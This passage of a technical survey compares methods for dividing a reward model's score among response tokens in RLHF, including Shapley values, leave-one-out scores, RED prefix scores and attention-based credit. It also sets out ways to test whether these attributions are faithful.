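where C(N, s) is the number of ways to choose s tokens from N. The weight is infinite when s is 0 or N, which forces the formula to match the scores of the empty and complete texts exactly. For "not good", the two single words have equal weight and the fit gives −2 and 0, as before. The weight that Koo and colleagues print is a different one, copied from the Shapley formula, and it is undefined for the complete text because it requires the factorial of −1. This shouldn't affect their results, since they say that they compute Owen values in practice.

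A formula that adds up a separate contribution from each word can't match all four scores in the example. The Kernel SHAP fit predicts −2 for "not" alone and 0 for "good" alone, but the reward model scores them 0 and 2.

### Mixing attributions by Bayesian optimisation

Koo and colleagues consider these attributions noisy, so they combine several of them and search for the best mixture. They first turn each set of token scores into positive shares with a softmax. With SHAP scores alone, the reward is then

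reward at token i = w_1 × softmax(φ)_i × r + w_2 × (sparse reward at token i)

where w_1 and w_2 add up to 1. Versions with more sources also include shares from LIME, from attention weights or from both, each with its own weight.

The softmax causes a problem when the response has a negative score. For "not good", the Shapley values of −2 and 0 become shares of 12% and 88%. If all the weight is on SHAP, multiplying these shares by the score of −2 gives "not" −0.24 and "good" −1.76. Most of the penalty falls on "good", even though its Shapley value is 0. When the score is positive, the tokens stay in the same order as their Shapley values, but a token with a negative Shapley value still gets a positive reward. Average test scores in the paper's experiments were above 4, so negative scores may have been uncommon.

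To choose the weights, Koo and colleagues use Bayesian optimisation, a method for finding good settings when each test is expensive. It fits a statistical model, here a Gaussian process, to the results so far. The Gaussian process predicts the result for untested settings and how uncertain each prediction is, and the search uses both to choose what to try next. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Choose a set of mixing weights. The first five sets are spread across the range of possibilities, and the Gaussian process guides the later ones.
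2. Train the policy briefly with PPO on the mixed rewards, using 80 examples.
3. Measure the average reward of the policy's responses on validation prompts, and update the Gaussian process with the result.
4. If this is the best result so far, save the policy as the starting point for the next trial.
5. After 25 trials, train a new policy with the best weights.

The search maximises validation reward and never tests faithfulness, meaning whether a token's share predicts how the score changes when that token changes. It will therefore select an inaccurate mixture if that mixture produces a policy with a higher average reward.

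The validation reward is an imperfect measure even of usefulness. Later trials can start from a better policy, so a good result may come partly from earlier training as well as from the new weights. The number of trials is also small. A mixture of SHAP, LIME and attention did worse than some mixtures of two, so the search did not always find the best weights, since it could have set the third weight to zero. Koo and colleagues draw the same conclusion and suggest that the larger search needed more exploration.

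### Replacing whole sentences

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, argue that Shapley shares can be sensitive to noise in the reward model's scores and that splitting a reward too finely can amplify the noise. They begin with sentences and, instead of leaving gaps, replace each sentence with several alternative versions. For version k of sentence i, they record the change in the reward, ΔR, and the change in the sentence's embedding, δ. They then fit a vector v_i to minimise

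Σ_k (ΔR_{i,k} − v_i · δ_{i,k})² + λ |v_i|²

This is a ridge regression, in which the λ term keeps the coefficients small. The resulting vector describes which changes in the sentence's meaning would raise or lower the reward.

A bargaining formula turns the vectors into positive weights that divide the whole score. If the vectors for different sentences are perpendicular, each sentence's weight is proportional to the length of its vector. Length doesn't show whether a sentence raised or lowered the score, so a sentence gets a large weight when the reward is sensitive to its content in either direction.

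In the last step, a small network trained alongside the policy divides each sentence's reward among its tokens, without using the reward model's response to changes. The final token rewards are therefore partly an attribution and partly the output of a separate model.

### RED and prefix scores

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RED*, compare successive beginnings of the response. A prefix score is the reward model's output on the response up to a given token, and each token's share is the change in that score when the token is added:

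share_t = r(prompt, tokens 1 to t) − r(prompt, tokens 1 to t − 1)

Scoring every prefix takes little extra compute because the forward pass that scores the whole response already computes a hidden state for each prefix. RED applies the reward model's final weights to the hidden state at each position and takes the difference between neighbouring results.

For "not good", RED gives "not" 0 − 0 = 0 and "good" −2 − 0 = −2. It doesn't use the score of "good" on its own. RED follows the written order, which is only one of the orders the Shapley value averages over. It also fixes a token's share as soon as the token appears, so "not" would get 0 whatever word came next.

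The first token has no earlier response token to compare with, so RED compares it with the reward model's output on the prompt alone. When all the shares are added, the intermediate scores cancel and leave

total = r(prompt, response) − r(prompt alone)

If the prompt alone scores −4 and the complete response scores 1, the shares add up to 5. They add up to the original score only when the prompt alone scores 0, though Li and colleagues leave out this condition in their introduction. Later in the paper, they acknowledge the difference and present it as an advantage because it adjusts the reward to each prompt. They also test a variant that restores the original total by spreading the prompt's score evenly over the tokens.

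RED can also mix in the sparse reward, using a setting β_c that works like SCAR's α. When β_c is 1, only the prefix changes count. Li and colleagues used 1 in most experiments and 0.5 for summarisation with Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, two of their three base models. For any β_c, the total reward is the full score minus β_c times the score of the prompt alone.

With β_c = 1, a token's reward-to-go is the full response's score minus the score of the prefix just before that token. It is therefore high whenever the score rises a lot between that prefix and the full response, even if later tokens caused the increase.

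Li and colleagues treat the prefix scores as running evaluations of the response, although standard training adjusts only the output at the last token. For the Reddit summary that Huang and colleagues scored, RED would give the end-of-text token 0.41 (0.65 − 0.24), more than 60% of the summary's final score, even though that token adds no words.

### The example under each method

| Method | Texts scored for N units | "not" | "good" | Total |
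|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | N + 1 | −4 | −2 | −6 |
| Shapley value, exact | 2^N | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Prefix changes | All prefixes, in one forward pass | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Even split | 1 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The table assumes that every method uses the same score for "not" without "good". SCAR would score "not" followed by a blank, while RED would use the reward model's output at "not", before anything follows it. A real reward model could give different scores in these two cases, so the methods might start from different scores as well as divide them differently.

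## Why do the methods disagree about the same response?

Two methods can split the same score differently because they measure different things, in which case both splits can be right. They can also differ because one result is an artifact of the method. For example, a method that replaces tokens with blanks may partly measure how the reward model scores text full of blanks. A developer who mistakes that effect for a preference will be wrong about what the model rewards.

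### Words that interact

In the "not good" example, leave-one-out scores, Shapley values and prefix changes all use the same four scores. They disagree because the two words interact. "Not" scores 0 on its own and "good" scores 2, so if each word simply added its own amount, the response would score 2. It actually scores −2, which means that the combination contributes −4:

−2 = 0 from "not" + 2 from "good" − 4 from the combination

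The scores don't determine how to divide the −4 between the two words. Leave-one-out assigns all of it to each word, the Shapley value assigns half to each, and prefix changes assign all of it to whichever word comes second.

| Method | "not" | "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0 − 4 = −4 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| Shapley value | 0 − 2 = −2 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Prefix changes | 0 | 2 − 4 = −2 |

Gradient methods differ from one another in the same way. Let x and y run from 0 to 1 as "not" and "good" go from absent to present, and suppose the score is 2y − 4xy, which matches the scores of all four texts. At the full response, the slopes are −4 for "not" and −2 for "good", the same as the leave-one-out scores. Integrated gradients averages the slopes along the straight path from the empty response to the full one, which gives −2 for "not" and 0 for "good", the same as the Shapley values.

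Words also interact when they are redundant. Suppose a reward model gives one point to any response with at least one apology, and a response contains two. Deleting either apology leaves the score unchanged, so both get a leave-one-out score of 0. Their Shapley values are 0.5 each, and prefix changes give the whole point to the first apology.

When words interact weakly, the choice of method matters little. In Koo and colleagues' toy table for "I like apples", combinations of words add or subtract at most 0.2 points. Prefix changes give the three words 0.3, 0.6 and 1.2, Shapley values give them 0.32, 0.62 and 1.17, and leave-one-out gives them 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2. If the combinations contributed nothing, the three methods would agree exactly, so a large disagreement between methods that use the same scores is a sign that the words interact.

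When a score depends on combinations of tokens, there is no single correct way to divide it among them, so a developer has to choose a method based on what they want to know. Someone deciding whether to delete "good" needs the leave-one-out score of −2, and the Shapley value of 0 would mislead them.

### Scores for incomplete text

All three methods depend on how the reward model scores altered or unfinished responses, while standard training uses only complete ones. Shapley values depend most on these scores. The Shapley formula gives the same total weight to each possible number of other units present, so for a ten-sentence response, half the weight falls on comparisons with at most four of the other nine sentences present. By contrast, the leave-one-out method removes only one sentence at a time.

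*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proves that Bradley-Terry training on complete responses allows a reward model to give partial responses any scores. The loss contains only the scores of complete responses, so it doesn't constrain the scores of partial ones. The paper's example is a reward model that outputs 0 at every token except the last. A second model could give every complete response the same score as the first model does, but have outputs that rise steadily over the response. RED would assign the whole reward to the last token for the first model and spread it over the response for the second.

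The theorem describes what training permits, which may be far from what training usually produces. A real network applies the same weights at every position, so its outputs on unfinished text are unlikely to be random. Researchers have measured how informative those outputs are.

In *From Outcomes to Processes*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of responses from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, and cut both responses in each pair to the same length. The beginning of the preferred response scored higher in 57% of pairs at 5 tokens and 60% at 50 tokens. The 100% they treat as ideal is too strict, because the first five tokens often contain nothing that separates the two responses, and reward models also disagree with the dataset about some complete pairs.

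Xie and colleagues also found evidence that the reward models judged the fragments fairly sensibly. They used GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 as stand-ins for human judges, and the reward models agreed with these judges more than 65% of the time at every length. At 5 tokens, the judges' preferences matched the dataset's less than 45% of the time. The better of two fragments can still grow into the worse response. If a reward model scores each fragment as it stands, RED's shares describe how each token changed the appeal of the unfinished text, which may differ from the token's effect on the final score.

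*Nikulkov's* results support the same conclusion. Standard reward models did little better than guessing when their scores were read halfway through a response. *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025) reports a more encouraging result from using a DeBERTa reward model to score responses to 50 HH-RLHF prompts in three blocks. The correlation between the partial score and the final score rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's τ, which compares rankings, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.42 means that about 71% of pairs were in their final order after the first block.

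These correlations support using partial scores to choose between responses, as that paper does. They give less support to RED, which subtracts neighbouring scores. Suppose final scores vary by 10 points between responses, while the partial score within each response fluctuates by about 1 point from token to token. The partial scores will correlate well with the final ones, but the difference between two neighbouring scores will mostly reflect the fluctuation.

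Partial scores are weak even though the start of a response seems to reveal a good deal about which response people will prefer. *Shallow Preference Signals* (2025) trained reward models on shortened responses from UltraFeedback, another preference dataset. The models kept most of their accuracy with only 10% to 30% of each response, and on some tasks they beat models trained on the full text. But training a reward model on complete responses doesn't require its early outputs to reflect this information.

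Gaps in the middle of a text raise a similar problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) removed parts of math solutions and measured how much the scores changed. Their reward models learn to predict whether a solution is correct, without preference pairs. Removing the second half of the steps often changed the score more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed it most.

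A large movement of this kind could mean that the missing steps earned the score, or that the reward model penalizes any solution with steps missing. A Shapley calculation over the steps would count both effects as the steps' contribution. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that SCAR assumes partial text gets meaningful scores, and that this may fail for rule-based rewards that check only the final answer. Such a rule gives no credit to text without the answer, however good the reasoning.

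### What stands in for a missing token

Even if the reward model handled every altered text well, the result would still depend on the reference input. Deleting "not" gives it a leave-one-out score of −4. Replacing it with "very" gives it a contribution of −5 if "very good" scores 3, and replacing it with "barely" gives it only −0.5 if "barely good" scores −1.5. All three comparisons are accurate, but a heat-map shows one number and usually leaves out what the word was compared with.

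Xu and colleagues' experiments show that the question can appear to contribute little to the score when the reference is a blank, but a great deal when the reference is an altered question. Removing the question usually moved the score less than any other change to the question. Pairing the solution with a different question moved it more, and replacing the numbers in the question could move it most, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. A likely reason is that a question with different numbers contradicts the solution, which a missing question can't do.

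Changing the reference can reverse the sign of a gradient estimate. Suppose the gradient times the token's embedding is 0.3 and the gradient times the padding embedding is 0.5. The method estimates that the token raises the score by 0.3 if the reference is a vector of zeros, but lowers it by 0.2 if the reference is padding, because 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2. The accuracy of policies trained with P2T also changes with the reference.

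Madsen and colleagues deal with part of this problem by masking tokens throughout their language model's training, so that it learns to treat a mask as "no information at this position". Replacing a token with a mask then produces the kind of input the model was trained on. The same approach could work for a new reward model, but it wouldn't help explain an existing one, because retraining could change what it rewards.

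A reference can also come from the policy. Cao and colleagues' ideal version of SCAR would use the policy to fill in the missing words, and Hu and colleagues' method compares each token with the policy's other candidates. This suits training, where the policy's alternatives are the relevant ones, but a word's share can then change as the policy learns, even if the response and the reward model stay the same.

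### Why late tokens collect credit

Several methods give a large part of the score to the end of the response. In Cao and colleagues' example of a positive film review, Attention Based Credit gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to important earlier words. Koo and colleagues found that almost all their ways of shaping the reward still favoured the terminating token. They suspect this is because reward models learn from the output at that token.

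Koo and colleagues' results also have a simpler explanation. They mix the attributed shares with the sparse reward, all of which goes to the last token. In their runs without Bayesian optimisation, the sparse reward had 20% of the weight, so for a positive score the last token received at least 20% of the total regardless of the attributions. In one printed example, Bayesian optimisation gave the sparse reward no weight, and the resulting shares were more even.

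Attention weights are hard to interpret because a position in the last layer no longer represents only its own token. The vector at a full stop has passed through every earlier layer and can hold information about the whole sentence. The final position may put weight on the full stop because its vector summarizes the sentence. In that case, Attention Based Credit assigns the full stop credit for content that came from other words.

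A token can also receive a large attention weight and contribute very little to a head's output. The softmax makes each head's weights sum to 1, so some tokens must receive weight even when nothing in the text is relevant to that head. Researchers call the tokens that collect this weight attention sinks. Each token contributes its attention weight times its value vector, so even a large weight has almost no effect if the value vector is close to zero. Chan and colleagues use only the weights, not the value vectors. They also rescale the weights over the response, so the tokens' shares are the same whether the response received 5% or 95% of the reward model's attention.

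Some of the emphasis on late tokens may nevertheless be real. Zang (2025), in *Alleviating Attention Hacking in Discriminative Reward Modeling through Interaction Distillation*, trained a reward model on HH-RLHF and divided each test sequence, including the prompt, into ten equal stages. Attention rose fairly steadily through the sequences the model classified correctly and jumped in the late stages of those it got wrong. When Zang masked the sequences from the front, accuracy stayed stable at first and dropped sharply only after the masks covered 80% of the text, which suggests that the end of the sequence was often enough to identify the preferred response.

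Zang says the emphasis on late tokens comes from causal attention, which stops each position from attending to later ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since the final position can attend to every token.

*Shallow Preference Signals* found much of the information near the beginning of a text, yet a reward model can manage with only the last fifth. Both can be true if good responses show their quality throughout. The early and late parts would then be like the two apologies, where either one is enough. Leave-one-out would give both parts little credit, and Shapley values would split the credit between them. Zang's test also measures accuracy, which can stay the same while the scores change a lot, as long as the preferred response still scores higher.

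### Is attention an explanation?

Chan and colleagues justify their method by treating attention weights as a form of feature attribution, because the weights show which tokens the model focuses on. Cao and colleagues reject attention weights as a basis for assigning credit fairly and cite a dispute that began in 2019.

Jain and Wallace opened the debate over attention as explanation with *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied recurrent networks, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with an attention layer on top. The attention weights often had little correlation with gradients or leave-one-out scores. They could also replace the weights with very different ones and leave the network's prediction almost unchanged. They argued that if two incompatible heat-maps go with the same output, neither can be taken as the reason for it.

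In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights separately for each example, while a real network has to produce its weights by a single learned procedure. When they trained whole networks to make similar predictions with different attention, the alternative weights were less informative than the originals in a simpler test model. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false, and that whether attention counts as an explanation depends on how the term is defined. But they did find tasks where uniform weights worked about as well as learned ones, which left nothing for attention to explain on those tasks.

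The definition of faithfulness used for reward models requires an attribution to predict how the score changes. By that definition, the weak correlation between attention and leave-one-out scores is evidence against attention. It isn't decisive, because leave-one-out scores can mislead when words interact or when removing a word leaves unnatural text. Replacing the attention weights gives weaker evidence, because it shows that other weights would have given the same output, while a developer wants to know about the weights the model used.

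Neither paper tested a reward model. Their networks had a single attention layer, while a transformer has many, and Attention Based Credit uses only the last one. The 2019 dispute is therefore a reason to test attention shares on reward models, but it doesn't show how well they would work there.

### Lost signs and the missing zero

Some disagreements appear only in the last step, when a method converts its estimates into per-token rewards. The softmax that Koo and colleagues use can put most of a penalty on the wrong token, as it did with "not good".

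P2T's absolute values avoid that mistake when the score is negative, but they can give the largest reward to a harmful token when the score is positive. The table compares the two rules at scores of −1 and 1 for a response whose three tokens have attributions of −2, 1 and 0.

| Rule | Score | Culprit (−2) | Helpful token (1) | Neutral token (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | −1 | −0.04 | −0.71 | −0.26 |
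| Softmax | 1 | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| Absolute values | −1 | −0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |
| Absolute values | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

The worked example from Koo and colleagues contains only positive attributions, so the softmax reversal doesn't arise there. Their high average scores suggest that it was uncommon in training too, although a minority of scores could still have been negative. Losing the signs matters less for training than for explanation, because PPO compares rewards with the value model's predictions, and a small positive reward can still fall below the prediction.

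Whether a score is positive or negative means little in any case, because Bradley-Terry training leaves the zero arbitrary. As Rashid and colleagues set out the loss, it compares only responses to the same prompt, so a reward model could even add a different constant c for every prompt x. The constant also drops out of the best policy. With a drift penalty of strength β, the best policy's probability for a response y is

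π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Adding c multiplies the top and Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change, but the token shares can. In the table, adding 2 points to every score moves the response from −1 to 1, and under the softmax rule the helpful token goes from the largest penalty to the largest reward.

The arbitrary constant also makes it misleading to compare shares between prompts. Suppose "sorry" has 5% of the attention in two responses to different prompts, and the responses score −2 and 4. Its share of the score is −0.1 in the first and 0.2 in the second, even though the reward model may rank the two responses equally high among responses to their own prompts.

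SCAR always scores the empty response at 0, which causes a milder form of the problem. In the 17-token film review from Cao and colleagues, the word "to" gets a share of −0.1. If the reward model actually scored the empty response at −3, using that score would raise every token's share by 3/17, or about 0.18. The share of "to" would become positive, but the tokens' ranking wouldn't change.

One remedy is to divide the difference between two scores among the tokens, so that the constant cancels. RED does this by subtracting the reward model's output on the prompt alone. But the prompt alone is an unfinished text, and by Rashid and colleagues' theorem, training doesn't determine the model's output on it either. Subtracting the average score of several complete responses to the same prompt, as GRPO does, avoids both problems. The total then has a clear meaning, but how to divide it among the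 tokens is still undetermined.

### What the impossibility results rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that a feature's attribution can be completely uninformative about how the model responds to small changes in that feature. This result applies to methods that satisfy both linearity and completeness (the shares add up to the change from the reference score), such as Shapley values and integrated gradients.

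Suppose two reward models each score a response one point higher at its current level of politeness than at the reference level, which is no politeness, and nothing else varies. A little more politeness would raise the score under the first model but lower it under the second, where the score has already peaked. A method that satisfies completeness must still attribute exactly one point to politeness under both models, because that is the whole difference in score from the reference.

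The theorem extends this to models with many features. For any attribution value and any behaviour close to the actual input, some model has both. Someone who has only the attribution therefore can't do better than guessing whether a small increase in the feature would raise or lower the score. The paper acknowledges that any summary of a model will be the same for some pairs of different models, but adds that here the models can differ in exactly the behaviour the user wants to know about.

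Defenders of these methods can reply that completeness was never meant to describe small changes. In the politeness case, the response does gain one point over a response with no politeness. The theorem also depends on models built to make the attribution fail, and real reward models may behave more regularly. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's advice to ask how faithful a method is for particular models and inputs. The theorem also covers only conclusions drawn from the attribution alone, and a developer who can run the reward model can make the response slightly more polite and score it again.

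The reply works only if people use the attributions for the comparison they describe. Policy training mostly doesn't use them that way, because each update makes some tokens slightly more likely than their alternatives. A token's share of the reward, measured against a blank response, may not show which of those alternatives would score higher.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features that tend to occur together can be faithful, stable and complete at once. "Complete" has a different meaning here, which is that the ranking puts every pair of features in order. The authors checked the proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics. The proof needs only the Rashomon property, which holds when equally good models rely on the features to different degrees.

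Suppose responses that apologise nearly always hedge too. One reward model might learn to reward the apology and another the hedge, and both could predict people's preferences equally well. A faithful ranking has to put apologies first for one model and hedges first for the other. A stable ranking has to be the same for both models, and a complete ranking can't leave apologies and hedges tied, so no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete.

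A developer who wants to explain one particular reward model can easily accept this result, because they need attributions that are faithful to that model and can give up stability across models. The result is a more serious problem for someone who uses one reward model's attributions to learn what its training data rewards, because retraining on the same data could produce a reward model with the same accuracy and the opposite ranking.

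## How can faithfulness be tested, and what have the tests on reward models found?

Testing whether an attribution is faithful requires a second set of scores, either for altered responses or from an altered reward model. Researchers use four main kinds of test, and an inaccurate attribution can pass any of them. They have tested verbal explanations of reward models and attributions to a network's internal parts, but apparently no one has published a test of per-token attributions on a language reward model.

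### Deletion tests

*ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for language models that give reasons for their predictions, defines two deletion tests. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the model's output when a researcher deletes the tokens that the attribution ranks highest. Sufficiency is the drop when the researcher keeps only those tokens. For a reward model r and a set T of top-ranked tokens,

comprehensiveness = r(response) − r(response without T)

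sufficiency = r(response) − r(T alone)

A good attribution should have high comprehensiveness, because deleting the words that produced the score should lower it. It should also have low sufficiency, because those words alone should produce most of the score.

Both results depend on how many tokens T contains. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022) points out that results can't be compared between datasets if each uses a different number. *ERASER* has a version that averages the results over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

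Both measures are differences between two scores, so a reward model's arbitrary zero point cancels out, but its scale still affects the result. In Nadaf's experiments, the average gap between preferred and rejected responses was 4.5 to 9.4 points for a Skywork reward model, depending on the type of prompt. It was 0.02 to 0.10 points for ArmoRM, which combines 19 ratings. A one-point drop is therefore modest for the Skywork model but many times the average gap for ArmoRM.

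Deleting tokens also damages the text, so a reward model that rewards fluency or length will lower the score whichever tokens are deleted. A drop is therefore weak evidence of faithfulness unless it exceeds the drop from deleting the same number of random tokens. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because the top 20% of a 300-token response is 60 scattered tokens, and a reward model may give such a fragment a low score regardless of which tokens it contains.

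*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many researchers replace tokens with a fixed stand-in instead of deleting them, which at least preserves the length. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) describes softer versions of both tests, which set randomly chosen coordinates of each token's embedding to zero. In the soft comprehensiveness test, a token with an importance of 0.8 loses about 80% of its coordinates. No token disappears completely, but reward models aren't trained on partly erased embeddings either.

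The standard versions also use only the order of the tokens and ignore the size of their shares. An attribution that gives the top token 90% of the score gets the same mark as one that gives it 11%, provided the rankings match. Developers therefore can't use these tests to check whether an attribution gives a phrase the right number of points.

The truncation experiments by Xu and colleagues didn't test attributions, because the researchers themselves chose which parts to delete. They also measured the absolute change in the score, which doesn't show whether a deletion raised or lowered it.

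### Why deletion tests favour deletion-based attributions

When T contains a single token, its comprehensiveness is the score of the full response minus the score without that token, which is also the token's leave-one-out score. Ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores therefore gives the highest possible result on this test.

Madsen and colleagues define agreement so that the predicted change must come from the attribution alone, without running the model on the changed input. A leave-one-out score can't be such a prediction for a single deletion, because computing the score means running the model on the text with that deletion. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) similarly requires a test to construct the comparison text from the explanation without using the model's output. Comprehensiveness formally meets this condition, but computing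 a leave-one-out ranking already involves running the model on the same texts.

The advantage can disappear when the test deletes more than one token. Suppose the reward model that gives 1 point for one or more apologies also gives 0.3 points for a greeting. A response with a greeting followed by two apologies scores 1.3. In the table, each phrase counts as one unit.

| Method | Ranking | Comprehensiveness, top 1 | Comprehensiveness, top 2 | Sufficiency, top 1 | Sufficiency, top 2 |
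|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | greeting, then the apologies | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | the apologies, then greeting | 0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Prefix changes | first apology, greeting, second apology | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Leave-one-out does best when the test deletes one phrase, and Shapley values do best when it deletes two. Leave-one-out does worst on sufficiency with one phrase, where a lower score is better. All three methods describe the same reward model correctly, each by its own definition, so which one appears most faithful depends largely on the choice of test.

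Deletion tests can also repeat an attribution's mistakes. If an attribution partly measures how blanks affect the reward model's score, a test that inserts the same blanks will confirm the attribution's shares, even if the words themselves don't affect the score. Testing with a different kind of change, such as a natural rewrite, makes this less likely.

### Randomising the weights

Another check is to keep the response the same, replace some or all of the reward model's trained weights with random numbers, and compute the attribution again. The randomised model has lost what it learned in training, so the attribution should change. If it stays the same, it can't be describing what the reward model learned to reward. An even split across tokens correctly fails this check.

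Attention Based Credit would necessarily fail one version of the check. It uses attention weights from the last layer, which the network computes before it multiplies the final hidden state by the score weights w. Replacing w with random numbers would make the score meaningless, but every token would keep exactly the same percentage of it. Attention Based Credit would also split each of ArmoRM's 19 ratings among the tokens in the same proportions, because the ratings all come from one hidden state, even though they measure different qualities.

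The method ignores the step that turns the hidden state into a reward. The attention may still reflect what the model learned, because training adjusts the attention layers and the score weights together.

Passing the randomisation check is weak evidence of faithfulness, because an attribution can depend on the weights and still be wrong. For example, random numbers generated from the weights would pass. The check can also be hard to interpret for gradient times embedding. If a researcher randomises only the later layers, the embedding factor stays the same, so the maps before and after may share some features.

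No one appears to have published a randomisation check on a language reward model. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, say that gradient maps often "pass basic sanity checks", but their own reward models were for simple games.

### Planting a rule

Faithfulness is hard to judge partly because nobody knows in advance what a reward model rewards. A planted-rule test avoids this by training the model on data designed to teach it a rule the researcher chose. For example, a researcher could add "Great question!" to the preferred response in every training pair. If adding the phrase to new responses then raises their scores by 2 points, a deletion-based attribution should give the phrase about 2 points.

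*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) calls such tests "unit tests" and describes its conclusions as mostly negative. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) planted a rule in an image classifier by pairing birds with one background and dogs with another. To check that the classifier had learned the rule, the researchers tested it on pictures of sky and bamboo forest without animals, and it reached 97% accuracy. They then compared each attribution with the background region.

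People also judged the models from their attributions. They rated the normal model appropriately, but their ratings of the flawed model varied more widely. The paper concludes that an attribution method may reveal a planted rule without helping people make reliable decisions.

A planted-rule test needs controls for false alarms. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) trained models on medical images with a planted tag and compared attributions in three conditions: a normal model shown images with the tag, a flawed model shown images without it, and the flawed model shown images with it. For reward models, the first condition matters most, because if an attribution method highlights "Great question!" even for a reward model that ignores the phrase, the same highlight for the planted model is only weak evidence that the method detected the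 planted rule.

Tests that plant a known rule in a reward model can mislead if the model learns a slightly different rule. For example, if the planted rule rewards certain words combined with an exclamation mark, the model might respond only to the mark. An attribution that highlights the mark and ignores the words would then be correct but get a low grade. Planted rules also tend to be simpler and stronger than the preferences a reward model learns from ordinary data, so an attribution method that works on planted rules may not work on those preferences.

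*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* implies that a user can't tell in general, from Shapley values or integrated gradients alone, whether a model responds to a feature at all. That is what this test checks, so a pass on one planted model is evidence mainly about similar models.

### Rewriting one feature

A more natural way to change a response is to ask a language model to remove an apology or change the tone, then score the new version. To test a per-token attribution, the researcher adds up the shares of the score assigned to the removed words and compares the total with the actual fall in the score. This works best for features that occupy a few words. When a change of tone affects words throughout the response, it is unclear which shares to add up.

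Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found in *RATE* that when they asked GPT-4o to rewrite a text with one change, it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Comparing the rewrite with the original therefore measures the combined effect of the requested change and the corrections.

Their solution is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a negative film review contains typing errors and scores 1. GPT-4o rewrites it as a positive review, correcting the errors as well, and this version scores 4. GPT-4o then rewrites the positive version as a negative review, which scores 2.

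| Version | Tone | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 1 |
| Rewrite | Positive | No | 4 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Negative | No | 2 |

Comparing the rewrite with the original gives an effect of 3. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives 2, which is the effect of tone, because neither version contains errors. For a response y that starts without the feature, the general formula is

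effect = r(rewrite of y with the feature) − r(second rewrite, without the feature)

Reber and colleagues average this effect over many responses and prove that the average is correct under two assumptions. First, the unwanted changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o must be as likely to correct typing errors when making a review negative as when making it positive. Second, the effect of the unwanted changes on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature, without interacting with it. The paper presents these conditions as sufficient, and real rewrites may not meet them exactly.

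They also distinguish the effect of adding a feature to responses that lack it from the effect of removing it from responses that have it. These effects can differ considerably, for example when the reward for politeness saturates. A single attribution score per token can't represent both.

*RATE* measures how a reward model responds to a feature on average, whereas a heat-map describes one response. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, study individual comparisons. They take two responses that a reward model has ranked and modify them along attributes they specify in advance. The new comparisons show how the reward model behaves near the original pair. Such a method can only find preferences that correspond to an attribute on the list.

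### Heat-maps and experiments in simple games

Michaud and colleagues made an early attempt to find out what a learned reward function computes. They trained networks to predict the reward in a small grid world, where an agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal in one of two corners. Each input was a pair of images, from before and after the agent's move. Under the true rule, the agent earns the point if, in the second image, it covers the spot where the goal was in the first.

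The gradients were large for the second image and small for the first, so the network couldn't be using the true rule. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network gave 0 if a goal was visible after the move and 1 if not. This rule usually works, because an agent that reaches the goal hides it. They tested the guess on artificial inputs. When they removed the goal, the network's output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0. With many goals, the output was strongly negative.

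In the Atari game Seaquest, a map made by blurring parts of the screen showed that the network relied on the displayed score. The network's predictions became much noisier when the researchers removed the score. In Breakout, the map highlighted the ball, and removing the score made no difference, probably because the game updates it one step too late to reveal the current reward.

Michaud and colleagues recommend using heat-maps to suggest hypotheses and constructed inputs to test them. They also tried integrated gradients and Shapley values, which performed poorly in their setting. They knew the true reward, which researchers don't know for language reward models, so they could see where the network departed from it.

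*Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) calls this study the closest earlier work to its own. It also notes that reward functions designed to be readable, such as decision trees, can perform worse.

### RewardExplainer and explanations in words

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies rewriting tests to language reward models on a larger scale. A language model reads two responses that a reward model has scored and suggests behaviours that might explain the difference in scores. Each explanation is a short description, such as "Uses bullet points or labels for clarity."

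The researchers test each explanation in both directions. In the ADD test, a second language model adds the suggested behaviour to the lower-scoring response, and the score should rise. In the REMOVE test, it removes the behaviour from the higher-scoring response, and the score should fall. An explanation passes if both happen. The researchers then train the explainer to prefer explanations that passed over ones that failed.

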